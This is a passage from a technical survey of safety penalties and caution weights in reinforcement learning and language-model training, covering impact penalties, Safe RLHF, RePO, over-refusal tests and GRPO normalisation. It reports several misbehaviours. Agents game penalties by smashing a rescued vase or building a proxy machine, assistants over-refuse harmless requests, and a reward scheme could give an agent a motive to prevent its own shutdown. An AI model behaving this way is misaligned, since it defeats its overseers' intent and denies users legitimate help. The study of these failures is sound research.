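An agent can also game an impact penalty by cancelling its measured impact. In the Offset level, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and will smash at the end. The agent earns a reward for taking it off. Under some versions of the penalty, the agent rescues the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, where it smashes.

This happens because an impact penalty compares the actual state of the world with a baseline. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, the vase is broken there, so an intact vase counts as impact at every step. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for rescuing the vase and a penalty of 0.1λ for each later step with the vase intact. Leaving it safe for 10 steps then earns 1 − λ in total, while putting it back after one step earns 1 − 0.1λ, which is higher at every positive weight.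 Lowering λ shrinks the difference but never reverses it. A designer who looked only at task reward and measured impact would prefer the agent that destroys the vase.

Turner and colleagues removed this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the vase is off the belt, it stays safe if the agent does nothing, so the agent is penalized for putting it back but not for leaving it alone. With this baseline, the agent that looked nine steps ahead passed all five levels. The same agent failed the vase level when its baseline was a world in which it had never acted.

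A third option is to compare the world with its starting state. With this baseline the agent left the rescued vase alone, but in the Interference level it blocked the pallet, because the pallet's normal movement counted as a change. Similarly, in SafeLife's removal task with spawners, disruption of the yellow patterns rose from 9% without a penalty to 91% at λ = 0.5, because the agents were destroying new patterns to bring the grid closer to its starting state.

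Comparing each action with doing nothing also has drawbacks. For a car on a motorway, doing nothing means letting go of the wheel, so the baseline is a crash. The comparison can also remove good reasons to undo an action. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door and saves the vase.

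They distinguish undoing a step towards the task, such as opening the door, from undoing the result that made the task worthwhile, such as the vase's survival. A good penalty would encourage only the first. One proposed remedy is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains done, which gives it a reason to leave the vase intact. Lindner and colleagues object that this would also give the agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because shutdown would end the reward.

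Changing the baseline doesn't prevent every form of gaming. AUP measures the agent's own abilities, so an agent could build a second machine to gain power on its behalf. Naiff and Goel explain that this can get around a penalty on gaining power if the agent doesn't control the second machine. A measure based on the state of the world would not depend on whether the agent or the second machine caused the change.

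### Learning which side effects matter

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2017 work on low impact, takes a different approach in *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*. He calls the existing penalties too "syntactic" because they use a formula to penalize departures from a baseline, regardless of whether the changes are good or bad. He wants a "semantic" method for working out which side effects people would mind, and how much.

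He compares the vase with a piece of sushi on a conveyor belt. The agent should take the vase off the belt and keep it off, but it should leave the sushi there because it is on its way to a person who wants to eat it. The cases differ in what people want to happen to the object.

Armstrong proposes that an AI learn from many simulated environments in which human-like characters and other agents already get along acceptably. People often eat the sushi they order, and they rarely put precious vases on unsafe belts. The AI would learn a general habit of avoiding bad side effects from such regularities. Armstrong expects the AI to be far too conservative at first. An AI surgeon might even hurt its patients to keep their pain after the operation at the usual level. The next stage would reduce this conservatism while keeping as much of the good behaviour as possible.

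Lowering λ reduces the penalty for every kind of impact at once, including the kinds that people mind most. Armstrong's second stage could instead make the surgeon willing to reduce pain without making it more willing to cause injuries. His post is a research plan and reports no experiments. The first stage also depends on past behaviour being a good guide to what people want, so it would be little help to a chemical plant trying a reaction whose waste nobody has seen before.

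## Chat assistants with separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Armstrong wants an AI to learn from people which side effects they mind. Developers of chat assistants already do something similar on a smaller scale. They ask people to compare an assistant's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. The safety term is a learned estimate of how harmful an answer is. An assistant can get a good safety score by refusing to answer, much as the grid-world agents avoided side effects by standing still.

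### Scores learned from comparisons

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token is an action, and one answer is usually an episode. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A reward model learns to give every answer a score R such that

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))).

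If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, people should prefer A about 88% of the time. The developers then freeze the reward model and train the assistant to write answers with high scores. They also penalize the assistant for behaving too differently from the model it started as, because the reward model is less reliable for answers unlike those that people compared.

When annotators give responses a single overall ranking, each annotator has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for harmlessness. The caution weight is then implicit in thousands of these decisions, and developers cannot change it afterwards.

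### Two scores and a multiplier

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), crowdworkers compared pairs of answers, choosing the more helpful one and, independently, the less harmful one. They also labelled each answer safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 kinds of harm, such as privacy violations and incitement to violence. Workers agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

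Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings and safety labels. They needed the labels because rankings determine only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every cost would leave the rankings unchanged, so a limit on cost would mean nothing without the labels. The labels fix the zero point, so unsafe answers should have positive costs and safe ones negative costs. A cost model trained on rankings alone classified answers as safe or unsafe with only 55.4% accuracy, while the first cost model trained on both rankings and labels reached 95.6%.

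The assistant then had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost at or below a limit. A multiplier λ enforced the limit, as in Safety Gym, but with a different update:

λ ← λ × e^(αλ(average cost − limit)),

where α is the multiplier's learning rate. If α is 0.01 and the average cost is 2 above the limit, a multiplier of 4 rises to 4.33, while a multiplier of 0.5 rises only to 0.505. The multiplier can never reach zero, but once it has become small it recovers slowly. At that excess, it would need about 50 updates to climb from 0.5 to 1 and about 450 to climb from 0.1 to 1. This form of the rule is therefore poorly suited to restoring caution quickly after a long safe period.

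Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small early assistant that often gave harmful answers, and trained it in three rounds. In each round, they collected new answers and human labels, trained reward and cost models on them, and then trained the assistant. From the second round on, they also attacked the current assistant (red teaming) and added the successful prompts to the prompt set.

| Round | Starting λ | Learning rate α | Limit on average cost | Red-team prompts |
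|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | −3 | 464 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.04 | −3 | 636 |

The limit became stricter after the first round, whereas Simmer's loosens. Within a round, the multiplier fell once the assistant met the limit, so any decline in caution depended on measured harm.

Over the three rounds, the share of answers to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings on the Elo scale rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual version of that scale, people would prefer the final assistant's answer to Alpaca's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. In the third round, when the assistant was already fairly safe, training mostly preserved its harmlessness and added helpfulness.

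The researchers also trained assistants on a weighted sum with the weight on cost fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. Weights of 5 and above reduced harm at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the multiplier. This is reasonable evidence for setting the weight from measured cost, but the researchers tested no weights between 2 and 5. Safe RLHF also estimated the future reward and cost of an answer separately, which may have helped it independently of the changing weight.

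The evaluation concentrated on prompts about safety. Its results are therefore weak evidence about how the finished assistant treated harmless questions.

### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

A limit on average cost lets a very safe answer offset a harmful one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two answers with costs of −10 and 5. Their average is −2.5, so the assistant meets a limit of zero although half its answers are unsafe. The stricter limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used later would reject this pair but accept costs of −12 and 5.

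Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation. Their remedy, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces each answer's cost C with

max(C, 0).

The two answers now have harm scores of 0 and 5, and nothing can offset the 5. During training, RePO optimizes safe answers only for helpfulness and applies the penalty only to unsafe ones. The penalty weight rises after every batch that contains an unsafe answer, up to a ceiling, and never falls.

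This is the opposite of a decaying caution weight, but it doesn't necessarily make the assistant more timid. An average limit rewards the assistant for replacing an answer that has a cost of −5 with an even safer one that has a cost of −10, while RePO doesn't, because it counts both costs as zero. A high weight under RePO therefore penalizes only answers that the cost model scores as unsafe.

In one test, Peng and colleagues started with an assistant that already met the average limit even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the average limit made it no safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. They then compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, a method that trains directly on ranked answers and handles safety and helpfulness one after the other. The table gives the change in the reward model's score and the percentage of safe answers according to two judges.

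| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 44.0 | 23.7 |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.6 | 51.2 |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | 80.7 | 59.5 |
| | RePO | +1.01 | 96.1 | 72.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 41.6 | 22.0 |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.7 | 45.9 |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 53.7 | 25.0 |
| | RePO | +0.16 | 91.5 | 68.6 |

RePO produced the safest answers from both starting models without lowering helpfulness. The Llama results give a cleaner comparison because Peng and colleagues trained all three versions themselves, whereas for Alpaca they used the other teams' published models.

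The same cost model guided RePO's training and produced the "Safe, cost model" column, so an assistant that had learned to exploit the model's mistakes would look safer there than it was. GPT-4, which was not used in training, also ranked RePO first, so exploitation is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But GPT-4 rated over a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe. It judged mostly different prompts from the cost model, so the two columns do not measure how often the judges disagreed.

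### Refusal as the easy way to be safe

A refusal is harmless whatever the user asked. This makes needless refusal, or over-refusal, the chat assistant's form of over-conservatism.

Suppose a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −2, and a full answer to any question has a reward of 3. A full answer to a dangerous question has a cost of 6. A full answer to a harmless question about removing a virus from a computer should have a low cost, but the word "virus" raises its score from the cost model to 0.5. With a weighted sum, the assistant answers the dangerous question if λ is below 4/8 = 0.5 and the harmless one if λ is below 4/2.5 = 1.6. It therefore refuses only the dangerous question when λ is between 0.5 and 1.6, and refuses both when λ is above 1.6.

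The width of this range depends on the cost model. If it gave the harmless answer a cost of 5, the assistant would answer only at weights below 0.57, and the range would almost disappear. The assistant should answer a question about soup at any weight, because the answer's cost is no higher than a refusal's. Over-refusal should therefore occur mostly on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

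Researchers test for unnecessary refusals with harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts, including one that asks how to "kill" a Python process, meaning to stop a program. OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts, tested 32 models and found that the safer ones also tended to refuse more harmless requests, as Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) recount in *RefusalBench*.

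Weidener and colleagues' own test has 47 sets of three biology prompts. The prompts in each set ask for the same kind of protein-design work but differ in the target, which is a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, or one from a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls. In May 2026, refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models.

A refusal rate alone can't show whether a model refuses the right requests. The researchers also used Youden's J, which subtracts the rate of mistaken refusals from the rate of correct ones. An assistant that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, though it ranked only seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 was more cautious than earlier versions but no better at detecting the risky requests, and it scored 65% lower.

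### Current rates of needless refusal

Refusals of everyday requests are now fairly rare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for three open-weight models on 100,000 real chat prompts: 2.3% for Beam, 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Some of these prompts may have deserved a refusal. Beam answered fewer harmless requests on sensitive subjects but was not unusually cautious in ordinary conversation, as we would expect from the example of the virus and the soup.

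Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports separate tests, in seven languages, with harmful requests and with harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model handled safely, then the percentage of harmless ones that it refused. The company's website adds a system prompt, a set of written instructions that includes safety guidance.

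| Model | Without a system prompt | On the website |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67 / 0 | 99.53 / 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34 / 0.09 | 98.54 / 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67 / 0.59 | 99.20 / 1.54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94 / 0.01 | 99.54 / 0.59 |

For every model, the instructions made answers safer and needless refusals more common. Fable 5.1's unsafe responses fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, while it refused about one harmless request in 300. But models that refused more harmless requests were not always safer. Sonnet 5 refused the most in both settings and was not the safest in either. In a separate test of security-related coding, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

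These figures leave out the filters that Anthropic runs around its models, and users may encounter far more caution because of them. After the launch of Claude Fable 5, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. The testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. In Weidener and colleagues' test, 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same policy code, which also suggests a shared mechanism outside case-by-case reasoning. Changing the caution weight in training would not affect refusals that such a filter causes.

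### Rewarding the right kind of response

Developers can also reduce over-refusal by changing what the safety term rewards. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this after a training run went wrong. The run used a reward model trained partly on human safety data, and the resulting assistant achieved a perfect safety score by refusing every harmless prompt in the test.

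The reward model gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers because the safety data, which made up 1% of its training set, contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. Only a third of the examples with harmless prompts included a refusal that annotators had ranked low. Mu and colleagues fixed the problem by adding bad refusals to the examples with harmless prompts.

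Their new method makes the desired response explicit. A written policy assigns each request one of three responses: a brief refusal, a sympathetic refusal for someone in distress, or full compliance. A separate language model, the grader, then estimates whether simple statements about the answer are true, for instance that it refuses, that it judges the user or that it helps. The total reward is

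R + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_nφ_n,

where R is the ordinary helpfulness score, each φ is the grader's probability for a statement or a combination of statements, and each w is a weight. For a harmless request, refusing lowers the reward. For a request to build a bomb, complying lowers it.

A program fits the weights so that better answers score at least one point more than worse ones. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, it tries to reduce

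max(0, 1 + score of worse answer − score of better answer).

Suppose the ordinary reward model scores a needless refusal at 1.2 and a helpful answer at 1.0. The loss is 1.2, and it reaches zero only when the rules shift the scores by 1.2 points in favour of the helpful answer. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. The team needed human labels for only 518 answers, and used these labels to improve the grader's instructions.

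They compared three assistants: one trained only to be helpful, one trained with human safety data after the correction, and one trained with rule-based rewards. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. All three columns are percentages, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
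|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The assistant trained with rules needlessly refused 3% of requests, compared with about 15% for the one trained on human data, but it gave some unsafe answers. The human-data assistant gave none, yet its F1 score is lower than that of the assistant without safety training because F1 weights the two kinds of error equally. A developer who considers one unsafe answer worse than five needless refusals would rank the human-data assistant first of the three. On a set of unsafe requests from real chats, the human-data assistant also avoided unsafe content more often than the rule-based one (99.8% versus 96.0%).

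Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand. In a medium-sized model, multiplying these weights by ten raised the share of safe answers from 96.2% to 98.6% and the share of needless refusals from 9.7% to 12.3%. The increase in refusals is small enough that it could be due to chance. Because the rules also penalize needless refusals, increasing their weight has a milder effect than increasing a weight on harm alone.

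Two of their other tests help explain over-refusal. More capable graders led to fewer needless refusals at about the same level of safety, so judging safety more accurately can reduce over-refusal without the loss of safety that comes with lowering the safety weight. When a larger share of the training prompts were requests the assistant should refuse, it became safer but refused more. The mix of prompts therefore changes the effective weight on caution even if the reward function is unchanged.

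### Judging the answer instead of the request

Rules that require either refusal or full compliance work badly for requests with both good and bad uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two questions that asked for the same details about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one phrased in neutral technical language and refused the blunter one.

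Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the answer itself. One model rates its safety s from 0, for a severe violation of the policy, to 1, for full compliance with it. Another rates its helpfulness h on the same scale, counting both direct help and useful alternatives. The reward is

r = h × s.

Some invented scores show what this encourages when a user asks for dangerous instructions.

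| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| General explanation | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Explanation with borderline details | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

A bare refusal now gets little reward, so the assistant has a reason to look for the most useful answer that is still safe. No one has to choose a caution weight, because the formula implies one. A small loss of safety raises the reward only if each unit lost brings more than h/s units of helpfulness. This ratio is the implied weight, and it is 0.1 for the bare refusal, 0.7 for the general explanation and 2 for a fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.5. It rises as an answer becomes more helpful or less safe.

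The method's weakness, shown in the last row, is that a gain in helpfulness can outweigh a mild violation, which a strict limit on every answer would forbid. The method also depends on the safety score, because if the scoring model wrongly rates a harmless answer as a severe violation, a refusal earns more reward than the answer, as before.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, one with refusals and one with safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many ways besides their safety training. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour.

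| Comparison | Training | Safe answers | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | Refusals (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | Safe completions (GPT-5) | 90% | 56% |

Safe-completion training made answers more helpful without making them less safe. In automated tests, the controlled version was safer than its counterpart on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. Among unsafe answers to biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, the controlled version gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests for illicit help. Yuan and colleagues think these were mostly minor violations, which the formula would be expected to permit.

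The controlled comparison is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward formula, because the method also changed the example answers the model imitated before reinforcement learning. The largest gain in helpfulness came on malicious requests, where helpfulness is defined so that a bare refusal gets the lowest score and safety advice gets a higher one. For clearly harmless requests, the gain in the controlled comparison was small.

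*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give reasons and safer alternatives. Its own method leaves the decision to refuse unchanged but adjusts the model's internal activity while it writes, so that the refusal explains more.

### Lowering the weight late in training

None of these studies directly tested whether lowering a high caution weight near the end of training corrects any over-refusal it taught. A direct test would require training one assistant at a constant weight and another at a weight that starts higher and ends at the same value, then comparing both on harmful and harmless requests. Safe RLHF comes closest, because its multiplier fell once the assistant was safe enough, but measured cost controlled the fall and the evaluation was not designed to detect over-refusal.

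In the example of the dangerous question and the computer virus, lowering λ from 2 to 1 should restore the harmless answer and leave the dangerous one refused. This can only work if the assistant still sometimes answers the harmless question. If it refuses that question 99.9% of the time and the developers use group-relative training with eight attempts per prompt, fewer than one group in 100 will contain an answer to reinforce. At a refusal rate of 90%, more than half the groups will. It would be safer to lower the weight before the assistant refuses almost every time, or to add examples of good answers to harmless questions first.

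Lowering the weight is also the wrong fix if the scores are at fault. Mu and colleagues' first assistant refused everything because its reward model had seen too few examples of bad refusals, and they fixed it with better data. If a cost model rates a harmless answer at 5 and a dangerous one at 6, only a weight between 0.5 and 0.57 will make the assistant give the first and withhold the second. A schedule that steps from 0.6 to 0.45 would skip that range, and the assistant would go from refusing both questions to answering both.

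The risk grows when people search for an assistant's weak points. An assistant can have a low average harm score on familiar prompts and still give dangerous answers to rare or new ones, and a schedule that relies on the average would lower the safety weight anyway. A more careful rule would lower the weight only while the assistant also withstands new red-team prompts, and would count each unsafe answer separately, as RePO does.

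A cautious start is less useful for chat models than for physical robots, because a chat model's answers during training normally go to scoring models and paid annotators. It is more useful for assistants that can send messages or change files during training, because their mistakes can have consequences before release.

Developers can also adjust caution after training. Anthropic's system prompts made the same trained models more careful on the company's website, though the models also refused a few more requests. A developer can remove an instruction that proves too strict without retraining the model.

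## When the weight as set differs from its effect: language-model training in 2025 and 2026

Lowering the caution weight may not reduce the safety term's influence in group-relative training, which many developers now use for language models, because the algorithm rescales the rewards before the model learns from them. A reward term's effective weight is its actual influence on the training updates. It depends on this rescaling, on how much each reward varies from answer to answer, and on which other rewards the developer adds.

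### How dividing by the spread cancels a decay

In group-relative training with GRPO, the reward for each answer in a group becomes an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group are spread. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and larger advantages cause larger changes.

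Suppose four answers all solve the task and earn a task reward of 1, but two have a safety fault that carries a penalty of λ.

| Answers | Reward at λ = 1 | Advantage | Reward at λ = 0.01 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two without a fault | 1 | +1 | 1 | about +1 |
| Two with a fault | 0 | −1 | 0.99 | about −1 |

At λ = 1, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. At λ = 0.01, they are 0.995 and 0.005. The model therefore learns to avoid the fault just as strongly after a hundredfold cut in the caution weight.

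The advantages at λ = 0.01 are about 1 rather than exactly 1 because programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is 0.0001, the advantages are 0.98 at λ = 0.01 and fall to 0.5 only at λ = 0.0002. At λ = 0, all four rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. A smooth schedule therefore barely changes the advantages until λ is almost zero, when they drop abruptly.

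This happens when every answer in a group earns the same task reward, so their total rewards differ only in the safety term. If the task rewards differ, lowering λ works much as intended. Suppose two answers solve the task and two fail, and one answer in each pair has a fault. The fault lowers an answer's advantage by 1.41 at λ = 1, but by only 0.02 at λ = 0.01.

The effect of a decay therefore depends on how often the model succeeds. With eight attempts per prompt, all eight succeed in 0.4% of groups if the success rate is 50%, in 43% if it is 90%, and in 92% if it is 99%. A schedule that lowers the caution weight as the model improves becomes less effective at the stage when the developer wants it to work. This may be one reason FAULT's fading penalty still separated most groups of attempts three-quarters of the way through training.

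Full-strength caution does little harm in these groups if the safety term is accurate, because the model can solve the task without committing the penalized fault. An inaccurate term does more harm. If the scorer marks harmless answers as risky, the model keeps learning to avoid them even after the developer has reduced the term's weight to almost nothing.

The penalty for each faulty answer is also larger when faults are rare, whatever the value of λ. If eight answers all solve the task, each faulty answer has an advantage of −1 when four are faulty and −2.65 when only one is.

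Exact ties are less common when a reward model gives graded scores for helpfulness. But if the helpfulness scores in a group differ by only a few hundredths of a point, penalties of 0.5 and 5 have nearly the same effect.

### Normalising each reward separately

A developer can avoid the cancellation by subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr.GRPO does. The advantages in the first example are then ±0.5 at λ = 1 and ±0.005 at λ = 0.01, so the training signal for safety weakens in proportion to λ.

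Another approach normalises each reward before adding them. *GDPO* (2026) does this within each group, then normalises the total across the batch of prompts, to keep information that GRPO loses. Suppose one of two answers is correct and well formatted, while the other is neither. Their total rewards are 2 and 0, which GRPO converts to advantages of +1 and −1. If the better answer is correct but badly formatted, the totals are 1 and 0, but the advantages are still +1 and −1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls this loss of distinction reward collapse. With separate normalisation, the better answer's total is +2 in the first case and +1 in the second, before the batch step.

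Separate normalisation preserves a decaying caution weight only if λ multiplies the safety advantage after the division. In the example with four successful answers, the task advantages are all zero and the safety advantages are ±1, so the totals are ±λ. If λ multiplies the safety reward before the division, it cancels in every group, including those where some answers fail the task.

*MO-GRPO* (2025) normalises each reward separately so that developers don't have to tune reward scales by hand. It found that plain GRPO can improve one objective in ways that worsen the others, and that its method trained more stably in tests on translation and instruction following. Making every reward contribute evenly helps when one would otherwise dominate only because its values vary more. A developer who wants one reward to count for less over time would still need to add a separate weight after normalisation.

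GDPO's last step, dividing by the spread of the batch, can also bring the cancellation back. If the model does the task so well that no group in the batch contains a failure, every total is λ times a safety advantage, and the division removes λ. As long as some groups vary in task reward, λ still affects how much safety counts relative to the task.

Separate normalisation also means that a group whose harm scores differ by 0.01 gets advantages as large as one whose scores differ by 10, so noise in the scorer can count as much as a real difference in harm.

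### Answers on which the rewards disagree

Separate advantages can cancel out. If an answer is much more helpful but much less safe than the others in its group, its advantages might be +1.2 and −1.2. These add up to zero, so the model learns as little from this answer as from one that is average on both counts. *GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes such answers from the update.

Their strict filter drops every answer whose advantages have opposite signs. A softer filter calculates

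|sum of the weighted advantages| / sum of their absolute values,

and keeps the answer if this ratio is above a threshold, which was 0.8 in the safety tests. With equal weights, an answer with advantages of +1.5 and −0.1 has a ratio of 0.875 and stays. One with +1.5 and −0.5 has a ratio of 0.5 and goes. The method also shrinks the update for a prompt in proportion to the share of answers it drops.

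The table shows average scores from two reward models, one for usefulness and one for harmlessness, over three sets of test prompts. Higher scores are better for both.

| Model | Method | Useful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | GRPO | 5.17 | 6.34 |
| | GDPO | 5.22 | 6.30 |
| | Strict filter | 5.27 | 6.35 |
| | Soft filter | 5.22 | 6.34 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | GRPO | 4.87 | 5.98 |
| | GDPO | 5.06 | 6.14 |
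| | Strict filter | 5.16 | 6.24 |
| | Soft filter | 5.15 | 6.19 |

The strict filter had the highest scores for both models, but the gains were small. For Qwen, more than half of the improvement over GRPO came from separate normalisation alone. The two reward models that produced these scores also guided the training, so some of the gain could come from exploiting their mistakes. Nobody checked the answers against human judgements in this comparison.

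Filtering also changes what a caution weight does. The weight matters most for answers that are helpful but risky, or safe but unhelpful, and the strict filter drops both kinds whatever the weight is. Training then doesn't reward a bare refusal for being safe, which might reduce over-refusal, but it also doesn't penalize a dangerous answer that is unusually helpful.

The soft filter would react abruptly to a decaying weight. For example, an answer with a helpfulness advantage of +1 and a safety advantage of −1 has a ratio of zero at λ = 1, so the filter drops it. Once λ falls below 0.11, the ratio passes 0.8, and training begins to reinforce the answer at almost full strength. A developer who combines this filter with a decay schedule would have to watch for that point.

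Liu and colleagues also measured how often the rewards conflicted. When they trained models to use software tools, conflicts often became rarer as training went on, though the pattern varied between models. But conflicts between helpfulness and safety persisted throughout. More training alone is therefore unlikely to remove them, and lowering the caution weight late in training still shifts the outcome towards helpfulness.

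### A small penalty with a large effect

A safety term can also have much more influence than its number suggests. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, used GRPO to train a small language model as a therapist. It held ten-message conversations with simulated patients, and another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored each conversation on nine skills from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as setting an agenda and understanding the patient. The reward was

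sum of nine skill scores, each from 0 to 1, − λ × number of safety violations.

The judge looked for four violations: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or a patient's difficulty in functioning. Huang and colleagues tried fixed weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, and chose 0.1. At that weight, a violation lowers the reward by the same amount as losing 0.6 points on one of the original skill scales, which run from 0 to 6, so the model could make up for ignoring a suicidal patient by improving a single skill by one point.

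Even so, the penalty made a large difference. The violation rate below is the average over the four categories, scored by the same judge.

| Model | Average skill | Violation rate | Failed to address a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.6 |
| Trained with λ = 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.1 |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.7 |

Removing the penalty raised the violation rate from 0.13 to 0.43, slightly above the untrained model's rate. The penalty did not reduce skill, which may explain why such a low weight was enough. If violations do little to raise the skill scores, the effect of even a small penalty can add up over 280 updates. A small weight would probably achieve less where the task rewards unsafe behaviour.

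Two clinicians who didn't know which model they were rating also found fewer violations after training with the penalty, though the drop was smaller, from 0.38 to 0.20. They rated only 20 conversations per model. Violations also fell with two patient simulators that Huang and colleagues had not used in training, from 0.09 to 0 with one and from 0.16 to 0.04 with the other.

Weights of 0.2 and 1 destabilised training. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the total reward often becoming negative early on and to the penalty restricting exploration too much. Negative rewards are an unconvincing cause, because GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group, and subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves those differences unchanged. Negative rewards are also a poor explanation for the instability at λ = 0.2. An untrained conversation had a total skill score of about 1.4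 and about 1.5 violations, so its average reward would be −0.1 at λ = 1 but 1.1 at λ = 0.2.

Errors by the judge may have contributed. On another set of conversations, which experts had labeled, the judge caught 86% of the real violations, but more than half of its flags were false alarms. A larger weight increases the effect of false alarms as well as correct flags. Whatever the cause, a schedule that decayed from λ = 1 would have started in the unstable range. Starting near 0.1 and raising the weight later, as with the walking robots, might have allowed a higher final value, but Huang and colleagues didn't try any schedule.

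### How a minor reward can take over

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied the effect of adding an easy secondary reward to a difficult main one. Suppose a model gets 1 point for solving a maths problem and w points for a short answer. It can give a short guess, which always earns w, or work through the problem, which gives a long answer that is correct with probability ρ. Working through the problem earns ρ on average, so training should favour it whenever w is below ρ.

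GRPO doesn't follow this rule. For groups of eight answers, Li and colleagues calculated the highest w at which each of two models still learns to work through the problem. One model initially worked through the problem in 85% of its answers, while the other guessed in 60% and worked through it in only 10%.

| Chance that a worked answer is correct | Limit on w, from average reward | GRPO, mostly working at first | GRPO, mostly guessing at first |
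|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

In the bottom right cell, the model learned to guess even at w = 0.001, the lowest weight tested. When the chance of a correct answer was 20% or less, it did so from both starting points.

This again results from dividing by the spread. If none of the eight answers to a hard problem is correct and only one is short, the short answer earns w and the others earn nothing, so its advantage is 2.65 for any positive w. Such groups are common on hard problems, so even a tiny reward for brevity pushes the model toward guessing as strongly as a large one would. A training set usually mixes easy and hard problems, so a single weight has to be safe for the hardest ones, and there may be no such weight.

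Li and colleagues then trained real models on maths problems. One secondary reward was for answers shorter than 200 tokens. Another, which simulated a faulty grader, was for negative answers, although only about 5% of the problems had one. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts, first with the brevity reward and then with the negative-answer reward.

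| Training | Qwen3, 1.7B | Qwen3, 4B |
|---|---|---|
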